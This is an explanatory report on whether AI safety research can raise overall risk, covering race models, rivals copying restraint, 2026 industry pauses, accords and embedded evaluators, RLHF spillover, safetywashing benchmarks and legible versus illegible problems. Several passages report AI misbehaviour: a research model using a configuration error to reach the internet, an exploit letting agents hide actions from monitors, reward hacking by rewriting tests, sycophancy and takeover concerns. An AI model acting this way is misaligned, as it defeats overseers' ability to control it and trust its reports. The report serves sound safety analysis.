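| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Each company has more resources | Falls if there are few companies, rises if there are many |

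## Do rivals copy a developer's restraint or exploit it?

In most of the race models, every company gets a safety improvement at once. In practice, each company decides which safeguards to adopt, and the careful ones will probably adopt more. If the safeguards are expensive, careful companies may fall behind, and safety research could help put a reckless company in the lead. Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, think rivals will copy good practice.

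### When only careful companies adopt a safeguard

The uneven-adoption argument has four premises:

1. A company with more capable AI also improves its AI faster, because it attracts more investment and can use its own models for research.
2. A company with higher safety standards develops more slowly than one with lower standards.
3. A reckless company is more likely than a careful one to cause a catastrophe.
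4. Unless the law requires safeguards, careful companies will adopt more of the ones that researchers propose.

Suppose researchers show that new AI agents need an extra month of testing before a company uses them for its own work. If no law requires this, only the careful companies add the month. Their rivals get ahead, and under the first premise, a small lead grows. Without the research, the careful companies would have kept their own quicker checks and might have stayed in front.

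Whether safety research does harm depends on how much ground the careful company loses to its rivals. In a hypothetical example, a careful company would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it led the field, and a reckless company would have a 20% chance. A new safeguard halves the risk for any company that fully adopts it.

| | Careful company's chance of leading | Its risk if it leads | Reckless company's risk if it leads | Total risk |
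|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 60% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Careful company adopts it and loses no ground | 60% | 2.5% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Careful company adopts it and loses ground | 40% | 2.5% | 20% | 13% |
| The same, but the reckless company adopts the cheap parts | 40% | 2.5% | 16% | 10.6% |
| A law makes both adopt it | 60% | 2.5% | 10% | 5.5% |

The safeguard directly reduces total risk by 1.5 percentage points. But when the careful company's chance of leading falls to 40%, total risk rises by 2 points instead, an offset rate of about 233%. The safeguard raises total risk if that chance falls below about 51%.

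The argument's conclusion is about which company leads, and a more reckless leader doesn't always mean more risk. If the reckless company adopts even part of the safeguard, total risk can fall below its starting level. The argument mainly supports regulation, since a law that binds every company removes the disadvantage of restraint. People who accept the argument usually want more money for policy work, ideally without cutting research.

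### How much do safeguards slow a company?

The second premise is probably the weakest. Safeguards do cost money. Testing uses computing power, and a company whose model fails a test may have to find the fault and retrain the model. A careful company may also refuse profitable contracts. In 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute with the Defense Department, which threatened its sales to federal contractors.

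The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough idea of how much moving computing power to safety affects who leads. If one of the model's three companies moves five percentage points of its computing power from capability research to safety, the equations imply that it finishes the 18-month dangerous period less than three weeks late. Its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to about 32%. Even a company that halves its capability research finishes only about four months late, because its computing power keeps growing in the meantime. It still has about a 27% chance of winning if its rivals don't react.

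These figures depend on how much customers reward the first company to reach the market. They also leave out delays unrelated to computing power. For example, a company that bars its researchers from using a new model until testers have cleared it might lose months of faster research while its rivals use their own new models.

The leading companies have roughly similar capabilities despite their different safety standards, which suggests that caution hasn't slowed the more careful ones much so far. But those companies may have adopted only the safeguards they could adopt without falling behind.

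### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders call their alternative a "race to the top". When one company adopts a good practice and does well, customers start asking its rivals for the same thing, and researchers prefer to work at companies that have adopted it. Regulators see that the practice is feasible and may require it.

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of rivals copying a developer's restraint. These policies commit a company to certain safeguards once its models become dangerous enough. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish them.

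The order of events fits the theory, but copying isn't the only explanation. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, so several of them were answering the same request. A framework is also easy to copy, because publishing one doesn't slow a company down until one of its models comes close to a limit the framework sets.

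Staff can press several companies at once. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They said this was needed because each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Many of the people best placed to lead a race to the top therefore doubted that one company's example would be enough.

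### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules let them respond to competitive pressure. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to staying more protective than the other developer.

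Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable case for rules that let a company loosen its safeguards if rivals drop theirs. If a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, a careful company that stops may lose its influence and prevent very little harm. Such a rule might even discourage recklessness, because a company that drops its safeguards can expect others to loosen theirs, which puts everyone in more danger.

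But a rule that makes sense for one company can work badly when all companies adopt it. If three companies are equally advanced and each will pause only with a significant lead, none will pause, even if all three would prefer to stop together. A rule like OpenAI's also lets one reckless developer lower standards across the industry, because each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct already justifies lowering its own.

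### What one restrained company achieves

Gan calculates what happens if one of his three companies holds back regardless of what the others do. All three start at 50% capability research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The two unrestrained companies then choose the speed that suits them best. The restrained company's chance of winning, which starts at 33%, can also be calculated from Gan's equations.

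| Restrained company's capability research | Rivals' capability research | Restrained company's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe if all three had the same limit | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

By holding back alone, one company out of three achieves a little under a third of what a common rule would, and it almost gives up the prize to do so. Its rivals don't exploit its restraint by speeding up. In the first row, they slow down and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with about 61% if they had carried on at 50%, so the offset rate is about −30%.

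Rivals don't always respond this way. When one company drops back, the others become more likely to win, and this changes how much they gain from speed. For a rival whose chance of winning is *p*, that gain is proportional to

prize × *p* × (1 − *p*) / (value without the prize + prize × *p*)

*p* × (1 − *p*) rises with *p*, a company's chance of winning, until *p* reaches 50%. As its chance nears 50%, a small head start wins the company more of the prize, which gives it a reason to speed up. But it also has more to lose in a catastrophe, so the bottom of the fraction rises too. Suppose a rival's chance goes from 33% to 40%. If the prize is worth three times what the rival would have without it, the fraction falls from 0.333 to 0.327, and the rival has slightly less reason to hurry. If the prize is worth only as much as what the rival would have without it, the fraction rises from 0.167 to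 0.171, and the rival has slightly more reason to hurry.

When one of *N* evenly matched companies holds back slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value without it. With two companies, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that value. Gan sets it at exactly three times, so a very small step back by one company has no effect on the others. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that value. Rivals are therefore more likely to exploit a company's restraint when there are more of them.

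In Gan's model, a less careful company wins, as the uneven-adoption argument predicts, but total risk falls, contrary to that argument. The model counts the danger from every company's project, so one company's restraint removes some danger whoever wins. If only the leader's system could cause a catastrophe, restraint that handed another company the lead would reduce risk much less.

A pledge by all three companies to keep to the safest common pace wouldn't last in this model either, because each company would gain by breaking it. A company acting in its own interest would accept another month of delay only if that month removed 33 times as much danger as companies bound by a common rule would require.

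Gan finds one other way to remove the reason to race. If every company immediately published everything it learned about building more capable AI, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But companies publish late and keep much of what they learn secret, and foreign rivals could also read anything they published.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

Few researchers have tested how people respond to a rival's caution in an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired volunteers they had recruited online. Each volunteer played a company competing for technological supremacy.

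In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move took them one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent played safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent played unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2.

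At the end of the game, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves they had made. For a player who made only unsafe moves, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who made unsafe moves half the time had a 30% chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk chose unsafe moves about as often as those facing 60%. Players who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to play unsafe. (The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members played unsafe somewhat more often than the others.)

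The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponents. Among players who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the estimate was only 1.3 times and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

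The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those who were ahead made fewer unsafe moves, but the difference was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimate was that those who were ahead made more unsafe moves. A simpler analysis that ignored these combinations of previous moves also found slightly more unsafe play by players who were ahead.

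An experiment with paid volunteers can show that people tend to match a competitor's risks even when nobody has told them to. This tendency could also help restraint spread, since players were more likely to play safe after their opponent did. But the experiment can't show how strongly a company would react. A board has lawyers, investors and months to decide, and it can talk to its rivals and to governments. Each volunteer's setbacks hurt only that volunteer, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI company would hurt the others too. Every volunteer also had a rival, so the results can't show how people would have played without one.

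### The pauses of 2026

Companies held back in 2026, though mostly after their own problems. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September.

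Rivals didn't join the pause. In the last nine days of September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Companies prepare such launches over months and would probably have gone ahead anyway, so these aren't good evidence that rivals exploited the pause. The pause was also too short to tell whether a company that stops for longer would lose the lead.

Rivals can copy a developer's restraint only if they know about it. If they first learned from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company had delayed training a model, they couldn't have copied the delay at the time.

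OpenAI also had reasons to pause that its rivals didn't share. Its agents had just escaped their restrictions, so carrying on risked another incident and possibly lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit like that may make other companies more careful, but out of fear of the expense rather than admiration for OpenAI's restraint.

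### A matching promise and a narrower programme

The clearest test of whether rivals copy restraint involves *embedded evaluators*, independent researchers who work inside an AI company and examine its models and safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the kind of access its employees have. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Within days, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also called for outside evaluators.

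More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to choose evaluators that do no other significant business with the company, and to give them full control over what they publish.

Agreeing on the terms of independent reviews was harder. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*). The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information,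 not approve whole reports. Competition can therefore weaken a safety measure even after every company has endorsed it.

In November, nine weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that it may publicly explain the limits on its work. OpenAI chooses which employees it can speak to, and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons.
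- METR is studying alignment and monitoring, with a narrower scope than it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes.
- Transluce is checking OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

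The evaluators can see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is valuable and has good partners but doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

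Reviewers with limited access can still find serious problems. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported an exploit they had found in an earlier pilot review, which OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

Anthropic may not have done more than the company that copied it. It named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in October Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

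It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's programme exists because of Anthropic's pledge. Altman's promise was a direct response to the pledge, so copying explains the promise well, but the programme had other causes. OpenAI was under pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and had already let outside researchers investigate it. Before the September pledges, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a shared body to test models, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). By November, OpenAI had also signed a separate agreement that required outside auditors.

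### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed that agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results.

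All six developers signed together, so none gave up an advantage to the other five, which avoids much of the uneven-adoption problem among the signatories. But the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump described it as "morally binding". Developers outside the group, including every Chinese one, have made no such commitment.

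The accord also sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Gan argues that it therefore won't slow the race, although better controls could still reduce risk. An agreement on speed would be harder to reach, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law. A company would also have more to gain by secretly breaking such an agreement.

On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set the first deadlines (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord doesn't require them to publish the auditors' findings, so a company may not be able to tell whether its rivals have complied.

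## Does safety research also make AI systems more capable and easier to sell?

Companies are slow to copy safeguards that cost them money, but they quickly adopt a safety method that also improves their products. The method then protects more people, but it may also speed up the development of more powerful AI. This *capability spillover* can happen in three ways:

- A training method meant for safety makes models better at their work.
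- It makes a product reliable enough to sell, and the revenue pays for more powerful models.
- Research on how models work gives engineers ideas for better designs.

Unlike risk compensation, spillover doesn't require a developer to become bolder.

Reliability matters because dangerous products often don't sell. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a cleaning robot that would never make a profit because it occasionally kills babies. Coding agents have a milder problem called *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, an agent rewarded for writing programs that pass their tests may learn to rewrite the tests. Customers dislike this because their programs don't work, and safety researchers worry that a more capable system could do it without anyone noticing. When Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it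 advertised that they were 65% less likely than their predecessor to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks prone to them. This improved safety and gave Anthropic a selling point, though nobody outside the company knows how many sales it brought.

### How human feedback makes a chatbot

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. At this stage it can continue a document, but it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then usually train it to imitate good answers (*supervised fine-tuning*). In RLHF, people also compare several of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in early 2022 and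 for ChatGPT that November.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work, then move on to methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check.

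The work spread as safety researchers changed jobs. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, describes several of these links. Geoffrey Irving led OpenAI's early RLHF work on language models before moving to DeepMind. There he helped start the company's first large language model and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. At OpenAI, John Schulman worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". Anthropic's first paper presented its assistant as a way to study alignment.

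Safety researchers were therefore closely involved in developing the first modern chatbots, but it is much harder to say when those chatbots would have appeared without their work.

### How much did RLHF matter to ChatGPT?

Christiano thinks RLHF made only a modest difference, because supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, works nearly as well. In 2022 OpenAI sold developers one version of GPT-3 trained with supervised fine-tuning and a later one trained with RLHF, and he had seen comparisons in which RLHF brought real but modest gains. He thinks ChatGPT caused a sensation because it was easy for the public to use and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. In his view they would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so on this account ChatGPT brought the discovery forward by about three and a half months.

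Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other company had built an RLHF system for commercial reasons. He didn't count Anthropic, since many of the same people worked there. Christiano replied that GPT-3 itself had improved a lot in the meantime, and that Schulman would have built something equally good without RLHF.

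The available evidence doesn't settle this:

- OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. *What just happened?* cites this against Christiano and takes the larger model to be one that had already had supervised fine-tuning. If it was ordinary GPT-3, the result shows the value of the whole InstructGPT recipe, not of RLHF alone. The small model may also have learned the tastes of the particular people rating it.
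- DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said of Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". But he was comparing it with raw language models, not with models that had learned to imitate good answers.
- In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened and insulted users. Habryka took it as a sign of what a chatbot without RLHF would be like, and called it economically unviable. But his account of its training relied on an outsider's guess, and others blamed poor training data.

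One commenter on Christiano's post suggested that RLHF does little to improve a chatbot's good answers but a lot to prevent terrible ones, which would fit much of this evidence. If so, ordinary benchmarks understate the commercial value of RLHF, since a large company may refuse to release a chatbot that embarrasses it once in a thousand conversations.

### How many weeks, and what did they cost?

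Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but accepted it once Habryka explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment of $200–500 billion, of which it was only 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result. Habryka estimated a larger speedup, partly because he thought this money would go more directly into building human-level AI than most AI investment does.

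To compare these estimates with a safety benefit, suppose each week of earlier arrival raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, an invented figure that equals about 1 percentage point a year.

| What sped up AI | Whose estimate | How much earlier powerful AI arrives | Added risk at the invented price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models | Christiano | A few days | About 0.01 points |
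| Releasing ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks | 0.02–0.08 points |
| Releasing ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks | 0.16–0.32 points |
| RLHF, if it deserves half the credit for ChatGPT | From Habryka's figures | 4–8 weeks | 0.08–0.16 points |

Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit. On that estimate, RLHF would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points or more to be worthwhile. It should easily do so if it, or something built on it, helps people control very powerful AI, but it may not if it only makes today's chatbots polite.

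The harm from speeding up AI also depends on which weeks of safety work are lost. Christiano points out that little work on reducing AI risk was going on in 2018, so losing a week of it did little harm. Suppose ChatGPT brought the whole AI boom forward by 12 weeks but didn't change its pace afterwards. The lost weeks would then come from before the boom, when the safety field had about 400 full-time staff, so the loss would be roughly 90 person-years of work. If ChatGPT instead made later progress faster, the lost weeks would come from a time when the field is larger. At its 2025 size of 1,100 staff, 12 weeks is about 250 person-years.

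Measuring acceleration in weeks also leaves out changes in who is competing. Habryka worried more about Google and Microsoft racing each other, because he thought they were less careful than the existing AI laboratories and expected them to make regulation harder. Another commenter thought that large companies might welcome rules that hold back smaller rivals, and that sudden progress could frighten the public into supporting regulation. Either effect could matter more than a few weeks of extra speed.

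### What did the early start buy?

Christiano's main argument is that researchers need to solve basic problems before they can study harder ones. They can learn a lot about how RLHF will fail on more capable systems by building it. Proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, use many of the same parts as RLHF.

But he concedes that he misjudged the timing. He had expected the more advanced methods to give interesting results with fairly small models, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on things that suited small models in the meantime. So the years they gained on RLHF were worth less than he had hoped.

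*What just happened?* goes further and claims that, to a first approximation, the next step after RLHF never came. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI when people can't easily check its answers, replied that RLHF was still the right place to start, because nobody could tell whether debate helped without a simpler method to compare it with. He also thought the essay assumed that the benefits of this research were close to zero. He said today's AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and asked how much of that is due to the research.

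### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano argues that RLHF's rising commercial value made it ever more certain that somebody would develop it. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* calls this kind of argument dangerous and says the harm from such work is much greater than it looks.

The argument that somebody else would have done the work anyway is weakest when that somebody else reasons in the same way. Suppose three safety-minded teams could each have launched the first popular chatbot in late 2022, and the next team would have needed another year. If only one team had held back, the chatbot would have launched just as soon, so each team could truthfully say that its own work made no difference. If all three had held back, the chatbot would have arrived a year later. *What just happened?* suggests that something like this occurred, since the main people who might have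 overtaken OpenAI were also nominally motivated by safety.

Christiano had another reason to doubt that delay would help. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then rushed to invest once they noticed their potential. If that rush recovered 80% of the time lost to a ten-week delay, only two weeks of delay would remain. This is an *overhang* argument, in which unused potential builds up and later causes a sudden jump. Critics reply that safety researchers have used it to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness. If every source of progress speeds up now, it is hard to see what would slow it down later.

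Some of the acceleration that people blame on RLHF came from decisions to build larger models. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led the effort to scale up GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. Christiano considers the role of safety-minded people in training language models a more serious criticism than their work on RLHF. Those people set out to make the models more powerful, so the result isn't really a spillover from safety research. Companies also chose whether to release their chatbots. Anthropic had one before ChatGPT appeared and didn't release it.

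Christiano expects the spillover from safety research to be small in most cases, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up AI progress. In another online discussion, he guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Over ten years, 1% is about five weeks. But a particular project can have a much larger effect than the average. A hundred safety papers may have almost no commercial value while another changes the industry, and RLHF is the example people usually suggest.

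### Can studying a model's workings help to build a better one?

When interpretability research shows why a model is good at something, engineers may be able to make the next one better at it.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines the link between interpretability research and an architecture called Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3. Interpretability researchers had found *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. H3's designers wanted an alternative to the transformer that could handle long texts with less computation. They tested older alternatives on toy tasks that required the kind of recall induction heads perform. The older alternatives did badly, so they designed H3 to do better.

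The case study predicted that H3 and a related design would have little effect on when powerful AI arrives, because neither seemed likely to become the leading architecture. Companies including Nvidia and IBM have since released models that combine transformer layers with layers from Mamba, a 2023 architecture that builds on H3. This success is only partly due to interpretability research, because engineers had used recall tasks to test neural networks long before anyone discovered induction heads.

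The example persuaded the case study's author that researchers should not publish most *good* interpretability research, and should share it in less risky ways instead. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* is more moderate. It finds no general rule and recommends deciding case by case, based on whether a finding would advance capabilities faster than alignment.

Defenders of publishing argue that interpretability has contributed to very few leading models, and that secrecy stops other safety researchers from checking a result or building on it. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* accepted that people should withhold a finding they strongly suspect advances capabilities, much as nuclear physicists once withheld certain measurements that could have helped build a bomb. But he saw no reason to treat interpretability as a whole with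 more caution than other research.

Withholding ideas can also hurt the researchers who had them. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, a member of the Prague research group ACS recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed how to give language models space to think in writing and how to make them better agents. They saw that these ideas would advance capabilities, so they didn't publish them and went on with theoretical work. Other developers later made such ideas central to their products. The group got almost no credit for its restraint, and for some time it struggled to raise money and keep its staff.

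Publishing matters less when interpretability researchers work directly with a company. For instance, what Goodfire learns as one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators could help OpenAI improve its models even if no rival sees it.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and present the result as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this practice and tested which benchmarks allow it.

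They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They calculated the score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of test results that best captures the differences between models. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

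| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
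| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so several safety benchmarks were at least as closely correlated with general capability as ordinary capability tests were. More capable models did better on tests of ethical knowledge but worse on tests of whether they avoid flattering users.

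These correlations mainly show that more capable models score better, whatever the reason, and not that safety research makes models more capable. For a donor, they matter more as a warning that some projects may have little counterfactual impact. A project that raises a model's TruthfulQA score may only achieve what the next larger model would have achieved anyway. This is less of a concern for a project that reduces sycophancy, which tends to get worse as models become more capable.

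A useful line of research can also produce a poor benchmark. Oversight researchers might use GPQA to test whether a person without a science degree can get correct answers from an AI expert. The AI's own score depends on how much science it knows, but the person's success could depend on the oversight method. Ren and colleagues reply that existing evaluations don't separate the effect of the method from the AI's knowledge. They recognise a similar distinction for the Brier score, which rates how well a model's confidence matches its results. The score can be used to compare two methods fairly on one model, but across different chat models it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and provides little other information.

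The study covers models from 2024 and earlier. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reported that alignment was still improving with capability on several measures, including how well models follow their developers' written rules. But it argued that the improvement was too small for the higher stakes of more powerful systems. It describes itself as an overview of intuitions, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from safety research and how much from capability alone.

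### When AI does the safety research

Spillover is hardest to avoid in efforts to automate alignment research. A model that can propose hypotheses, write code and interpret experiments can use the same skills to improve AI capabilities. *What just happened?* argues that if companies had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

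*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research and five areas of capability research on how easily AI could speed them up. It draws on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between three kinds of work. AI can most easily speed up work with a clear score to raise, less easily ordinary experimental science, and least easily conceptual work, where researchers mostly have to think. Some safety work has a clear score, such as trying to trick a model into misbehaving, but working out how a future AI might deceive its developers does not. If an AI assistant doubles the pace of capability research and makes safety research 1.5 times as fast, safety researchers will have done 25% less work by the time any given level of capability arrives than they would have without the assistant.

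Some researchers therefore want to make AI better specifically at conceptual reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects that the problems holding back alignment research also hold back capabilities. If so, a model that reasons better about alignment may also reason better about how to build its successor.

The head of Anthropic's oversight team accepts much of this overlap. His plan requires each generation of AI to be useful enough to help make the next one safe, without sabotaging the work or taking over. An AI that is good only at tasks with a clear score couldn't write a reliable report on why another AI misbehaved, so he wants progress on tasks that are harder to score. His critic replied that developers have no solid way to tell how close they are to a takeover, and could believe the plan was working until a takeover happened.

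### Methods that companies want to use

Safety research with no commercial value avoids spillover, but companies may ignore it. Christiano says that avoiding work that makes AI more useful is like opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will hate taxes more. Opposing those improvements might slow the growth of taxes, but everyone would have to live with a worse tax system.

Suppose five companies each pose the same risk. A monitoring system cuts a company's risk by 30%, but it makes AI agents slower, so only one company uses it and total risk falls by 6%. A new training method cuts risk by only 10%, but it also makes the agents better at their jobs, so all five companies adopt it and total risk falls by 10%. The training method is the better choice unless the added capability raises the remaining risk by more than about 4%. If a law required all five companies to use the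 monitoring system, total risk would fall by 30%, and the monitoring system would be the better choice.

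## Does fixing visible problems bring deployment forward?

When an AI company holds back a model for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it does so because of problems its leaders know about. A deeper fault that nobody at the company understood wouldn't delay the release. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that safety researchers can do harm by fixing the problems leaders see, because the company may then release the model sooner with the deeper faults still in it.

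A *legible problem* is one that company leaders and policymakers understand, so they hesitate to deploy an AI system until it is solved. An *illegible problem* is too obscure or difficult for them to recognise, or falls in a common blind spot, so they will probably deploy the system anyway. Dai's examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists or say they want humanity to go extinct. He gave no examples of illegible problems in his argument because he expected most readers to misunderstand them or dismiss them as unreal. In the comments, he gave unsolved questions in moral philosophy as examples. A commenter added the possibility that people might gradually lose power to AI systems even if every system does what its owner wants.

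Dai had the idea after feeling unexpectedly bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic. Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, but he realised that he wanted them to work on problems that leaders don't yet see.

### A timeline with one hidden problem

Suppose a company's new system breaks its users' rules, helps people make weapons, and has a hidden fault that the company's leaders don't understand. Researchers work on all three problems at once, and need 6 years to stop the rule-breaking, 8 to stop the weapons help and 10 to fix the hidden fault. The leaders deploy the system in year 8, as soon as they see no open problems, so people use it for two years before researchers fix the hidden fault.

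Now suppose a donor pays for extra work on the two visible problems, and researchers solve one in 4 years and the other in 5. The company deploys in year 5, so people use the faulty system for five years instead of two. If the hidden fault has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of a disaster rises from about 10% to about 23%.

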